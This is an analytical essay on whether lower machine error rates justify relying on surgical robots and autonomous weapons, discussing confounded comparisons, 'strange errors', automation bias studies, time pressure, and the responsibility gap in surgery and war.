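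Suppose surgeons seriously injured a bile duct in 3 of every 1,000 gallbladder removals, and a surgical robot did so in 1 of every 1,000 (both rates are invented). Over the 750,000 removals in the United States each year, surgeons would injure 2,250 patients and the robot 750. A health service that kept the surgeons would accept 1,500 avoidable injuries a year. By the same reasoning, if an autonomous weapon wrongly attacked fewer civilians than human soldiers would, an army that sent soldiers instead would kill more civilians.

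This conclusion depends on three premises: the machine makes fewer errors than people on the same cases, each of its errors does no more harm than one of theirs, and its errors stay as rare in use as they were in the test.

Comparisons often don't test robots on the same cases. Hospitals would probably give a new robot the easier patients, which could make a worse robot look better.

| | Injuries in easy operations | Injuries in difficult operations | Share of operations that are difficult | Overall injury rate |
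|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 0.1% | 2% | 30% | 0.67% |
| Robot | 0.2% | 4% | 5% | 0.39% |

The robot injures patients twice as often as surgeons do in both kinds of operation, but its overall injury rate is lower because a larger share of its operations are the safer kind. With the surgeons' mix of patients, its rate would be 1.34%. A trial that assigned patients at random would prevent this difference in patient mix from distorting the comparison. The trial should also compare the robot with the best available alternative, which might be a surgeon with software warnings on the screen.

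An error count also leaves out how harmful each error is. If each of the robot's injuries did four times as much harm as a surgeon's, its 1 injury per 1,000 operations would do more harm than the surgeons' 3. The robot may also injure different patients than surgeons do. Suppose 10% of patients have unusual anatomy and the robot injures only them. Their risk is then 10 in 1,000, more than three times their risk with a surgeon, while everyone else's risk drops to zero. If a scan can identify these patients beforehand, the hospital can send them to a surgeon and let the robot treat the rest. The overall rate would then be 0.3 per 1,000, lower than with the robot or surgeons alone.

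No test can establish that a robot's errors will stay rare, because future cases may differ from the tested ones. The robot can lose a large advantage over surgeons by doing badly in a small share of operations. If surgeons made 3 errors per 1,000 operations with any endoscope, and the robot made 1 with the current type but 50 with a new type, the robot would lose its advantage once about 4% of operations used the new type. A faulty update could also cause the same error in every hospital that uses the robot, whereas surgeons make their mistakes separately.

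If all three premises hold, the argument is hard to reject. Anyone who still prefers the surgeon needs a reason that justifies the extra injuries.

### Errors that no person would make

Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, offer a possible reason for discounting the machine's lower error rate. They imagine an oncologist who gets 950 of 1,000 judgements right and a medical AI that gets 990 right. The two disagree about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. Rathkopf and Heinrichs deny that the AI's answer is better justified just because the AI makes fewer errors.

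Rathkopf and Heinrichs build on an example by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in which a man called Roger identifies pictures of cubes almost perfectly but occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. Humphreys thought such a mistake should undermine our confidence in Roger's other answers. Rathkopf and Heinrichs define a strange error as one that results from a change in the input that people would not notice or would think irrelevant, and that people who knew the right answer would find radically wrong. In a famous case, researchers altered a photograph of a panda almost invisibly, and a network labelled it "gibbon" with a probability of 99%. Unaltered photographs can cause strange errors too.

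Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When people rely on an expert's record, they also rely on a shared sense of how people go wrong. A tired radiologist may miss a faint shadow, but will not mistake a lung for a shoe.
2. A network does not share this human background, so its error rate shows how often it is wrong but not what its errors will be like.
3. Nobody can yet predict which inputs will cause strange errors or how bad they will be.
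4. The same error rate therefore gives less reason to believe a machine's next answer than a person's.

Vandenburgh (2023) argues that a high share of correct outputs is not enough for trust. Users must also be able to know that an output is correct, which requires the algorithm to use the right features and to keep working when circumstances vary. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, recalls a program meant to tell huskies from wolves that relied on snow in the background. A strange error can be important even if it is rare, because it may reveal this kind of fault.

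According to Durán, Humphreys held that a single serious error can justify withdrawing the judgement that an algorithm is reliable, even if it hardly changes the error rate. Durán himself thinks such an error shows that one of the grounds for calling the algorithm reliable was inadequate, incorrect or missing. His example is the Ariane 5 rocket, whose first flight failed about 37 seconds after launch because a velocity value was too large for its navigation software to store. The software had worked on Ariane 4, but engineers had not adequately checked it against the new rocket's different flight path.

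Durán's approach is more practical than Humphreys's rule, which would disqualify nearly every classifier. But Durán's approach works best when investigators can find the fault. The Ariane investigators traced the rocket's failure to one conversion between number formats, but engineers may find no such cause in a network with millions of weights.

A defender of the robot can reply that strange errors are worse than familiar ones only if they are harder to foresee, catch or repair. If the robot cuts a duct, the patient is harmed just as much whether the reason was bizarre or familiar. In the chemotherapy example, the AI's lower error rate means 40 more correct judgements per 1,000.

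This reply is largely right, but strange errors are often harder to foresee. A surgeon usually slows down or calls a colleague when the anatomy looks confusing. If a robot fails on a case that looks easy, nobody will have taken extra care. Schneier and Sanders (2025) point out in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that existing safeguards suit human mistakes. Casinos rotate dealers because people make errors when they do the same task for too long, but rotation would not help with a network, which does not get tired.

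Strange errors can be easier to catch than humanlike ones if somebody is watching. A surgeon would immediately reject the label "gauze" on an artery, but might accept "cystic duct" on the common bile duct, a mistake people also make. If a drone has no contact with an operator, nobody can reject either kind of error. Errors are also hard to fix, because retraining a network on a picture it got wrong may correct that picture without removing the cause.

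Humphreys suggested accepting only models whose outputs never differ from the truth by more than a set amount. Rathkopf and Heinrichs reply that no finite number of tests can show that a model meets this condition. Enforcing it could also mean replacing an accurate model that makes occasional strange errors with a less accurate one that does not. Makers of surgical robots can instead limit where the blade may go, as with the orthopaedic robot mentioned earlier, so that a strange labelling error cannot cause a cut outside that area. Soft tissue may still move into the area.

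### How often people catch wrong labels

A common safeguard is to have a person confirm the machine's classification. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) explain that an autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target may attack immediately, while a false identification from software that only advises a person leads to harm if the person acts on it. They warn that the person can become a passive approver because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output.

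*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a 2025 experiment that resembled a targeting decision. In it, 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point had seven or ten seconds to classify each aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They gave an answer, received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022.

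When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases and the public in 18.2%. Both rates would be higher among people whose first answer was right, because those who had already made the same mistake as the AI could not switch to it. The cadets' training may explain why they switched less often, but they also did better in the practice rounds and knew more about AI.

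Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure is probably much too high. It appears to include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer, so that keeping the answer meant following the advice. (There were 516 trials in the analysis, close to the 524 expected if it included every easier round with AI advice.)

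Rejecting a machine's correct advice can be disastrous. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

In the medical study *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimates. The AI's estimates were quite accurate for about half the images and substantially wrong for many others. With the AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 under a time limit.

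The results look worse for the yes-or-no decision of whether a sample contains enough tumour cells for a type of DNA test. In 67 of 560 judgements, the experts switched from their first answer to the AI's. They corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. An adviser can therefore improve average accuracy and still do more harm than good when it changes an expert's decision. But some experts might have changed their answers after two weeks anyway, and no group repeated the task without AI.

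*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the experiment with the largest effect, in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten ratings were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
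|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the advice was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists followed it or made some other error in more than half the cases. But the table does not show how they would have done without advice, so we can't tell how much harm the wrong advice caused. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compares people's accuracy in reading X-rays before and after AI feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong, or by 9.6 among students. Based on the overall figures, the AI would improve average accuracy if it were right in more than about 26% of cases. That is a good result for an adviser, but it also means that the readers were a poor check on its mistakes.

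Studies differ on how common automation bias is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Three of the nine also did, and they found much weaker evidence of the bias. Several of the other six used online workers with no stake in the result. The mammography experiment is an exception, since radiologists made many errors on familiar work, though no patient depended on their answers.

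These experiments mostly use still images. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that no comparable experiment has given sonographers deliberately wrong advice while they scan a patient. A surgeon who supervises a moving robot has a similar task and even less time, so results from still images only roughly indicate how many of the robot's wrong cuts the surgeon would stop.

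### Time pressure and alarms that are usually right

Rosbach and colleagues gave their experts a ten-second limit for half the images. The number of correct judgements that wrong advice overturned stayed the same, at 19 of 280, but the average error in those cases rose from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points. With only 19 cases in each group, this difference could be due to chance. Across all the images, the experts gave the AI's estimate more weight under the time limit.

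An army can create its own time pressure. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes a British prototype, Project ASGARD, that supposedly cuts the time from finding a target to attacking it from hours or days to minutes. Human Rights Watch argues that an army that chooses such a system cannot use lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. An officer with an hour to approve 200 targets has 18 seconds for each, which is enough to look at an image but usually not to find out who is in a lorry.

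People also check less carefully when a machine is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose the robot proposes a wrong cut once in every 1,000. A surgeon who approves two cuts per operation and operates twice a week would see a wrong one about every five years. After approving hundreds of correct cuts, with almost no practice in refusing one, the surgeon could come to treat approval as a formality.

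Improving a machine can make the person checking it less effective, so that more errors get through overall. In an invented example, a machine is wrong in 1% of cases and the person catches 80% of the errors, so 0.2% of cases end in an uncaught error. If an improved machine is wrong in 0.5% of cases but the person now catches only half the errors, that figure rises to 0.25%. Testers should therefore measure the person and the machine together, because combining the machine's error rate with a catch rate from another experiment could give a badly misleading result.

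Warning people that an AI can be wrong may not help much. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports an experiment in which people classified images of cells. People without AI advice misclassified 4% of one type of image. When simulated AI advice was wrong about those images, people misclassified 35% without a warning and 32% with one. The warning made a bigger difference in a second phase, where people misclassified 24% of the same type without it and 15% with it.

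Explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. People also defer more when an output is harder to check. The robot's developer should therefore make checking easier, for instance by showing the surgeon a clear view of the tube between the blades before displaying any label.

The machine could also withhold advice when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, which can be dangerous.

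A person could instead identify the object before seeing the machine's label, as the cadets did. If the two labels disagree, the robot waits. This takes longer and catches only errors that the person and the machine do not share. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and accountability, so a hospital would need to test its own procedure. It could add wrong labels in a simulator without telling the surgeons which cases had them.

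### The responsibility gap

When a person does not catch an error, it may be unclear who is responsible for the harm. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that robots that learn can leave nobody responsible. Marino and Tamburrini restate his argument:

1. Programmers, makers and users may be unable to predict what a learning robot will do in normal use, and so cannot choose their actions accordingly.
2. None of them therefore has full control over the chain of events from building and using the robot to an injury.
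3. A person is responsible for something only if that person has control over it.
4. The programmers, makers and users are therefore not responsible for the injury. Since nobody else is either, there is a responsibility gap.

Marino and Tamburrini reject the third premise as a general rule. Control may be necessary for moral responsibility, but the law has long held people liable without it. Parents can be liable for damage their children cause, pet owners for damage by their animals, and producers for harm to workers or consumers. The principle for producers is that whoever expects to profit from an activity should also bear its costs. Society then has to decide which risks are acceptable and who will pay for the damage.

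The reply works well for compensation. A law could require the maker of a gallbladder robot to pay for every bile duct the robot injures, without anyone having to prove what went wrong inside the network. This would help patients and give the maker a financial reason to prevent injuries. Such a law would be less useful in war, because civilians injured by a foreign army can rarely sue the army or the weapon's manufacturer.

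But a maker can be liable for an injury without deserving moral blame, and the injured person may want more than money. Rathkopf and Heinrichs discuss what the philosopher John Danaher calls a retribution gap, in which a victim wants someone punished but nobody deserves it. They think developers cannot be blamed for failing to foresee a particular strange error if no investigation could have revealed it. But developers who know that strange errors happen can be blamed for ignoring that risk when they decide how to use a system. Rathkopf and Heinrichs therefore expect few cases in which nobody is to blame, and they support compensation that does not depend on finding a culprit.

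Matthias's argument also treats control over each movement as the only kind that matters. A company that releases a robot with an injury rate of 1 in 1,000 for 750,000 operations knows that about 750 patients will be injured, though not which ones. It controls whether to release the robot, for which patients, and with what safeguards. If the robot injures fewer people than surgeons would, the release may be justified. If the company skipped the tests that would have shown whether it does, the company can be blamed even though nobody could have predicted the individual injuries.

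Requiring human approval can put blame on the wrong person. When a soldier has 18 seconds to approve a target, the commander who set the pace and the officials who bought the system have more control over whether the soldier can notice an error. The soldier still seems responsible because the attack needed their approval.

### Why the same error rate justifies more trust in surgery

Even if a surgical robot and an autonomous weapon had the same error rate, the reasons for relying on them would differ.

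| | Surgery | Attack in war |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The patient can usually accept or refuse the risk | Civilians near the target have no say |
| Benefit to the person at risk | The operation is meant to help the patient | The attack is meant to help the attacker's side |
| Adversary | Usually none | An enemy tries to cause errors |
| Reversibility | Surgeons can undo some errors and repair others | A death is final |
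| Feedback | The patient can return, and the hospital can investigate | The attacker may never learn who was hit |

A patient can consent to a known risk in exchange for a likely benefit. Rathkopf and Heinrichs suggest that doctors may need to tell patients about strange errors too. A patient could reasonably choose a robot that makes fewer errors overall, even if some of them are bizarre. A civilian in a city under attack cannot make that choice. The civilian would still benefit from the robot if the alternative were a soldier who made more mistakes, so the lack of consent does not make the comparison with people irrelevant. But it shifts the burden of proof, because the attacker imposes the risk on people who get nothing else from the attack.

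An adversary can deliberately try to make a robot misidentify objects, so errors that were rare in testing may not stay rare in use. A robot that identifies a patient's ducts during surgery faces no such adversary, so a low error rate in a well-designed surgical trial is stronger evidence of reliability than the same rate on a weapons test range.

Feedback makes it possible to correct misplaced trust. If a maker expects 1 duct injury per 1,000 operations but finds 40 in 10,000 instead of about 10, it can withdraw the robot and investigate. An army that cannot inspect the places it attacks may keep using a weapon whose error rate has also quadrupled. Records alone may not reveal the problem, because unreliable AI conclusions may be invisible both to the person using them and in later reports, according to Human Rights Watch.

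These differences vary within each field. An unconscious emergency patient cannot consent, and a severed artery may kill before anyone can repair it. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles over an empty sea protects the crew who activated it and puts few other people at risk. Its crew could reasonably accept an error rate that would be too high for a drone searching for vehicles in a town.
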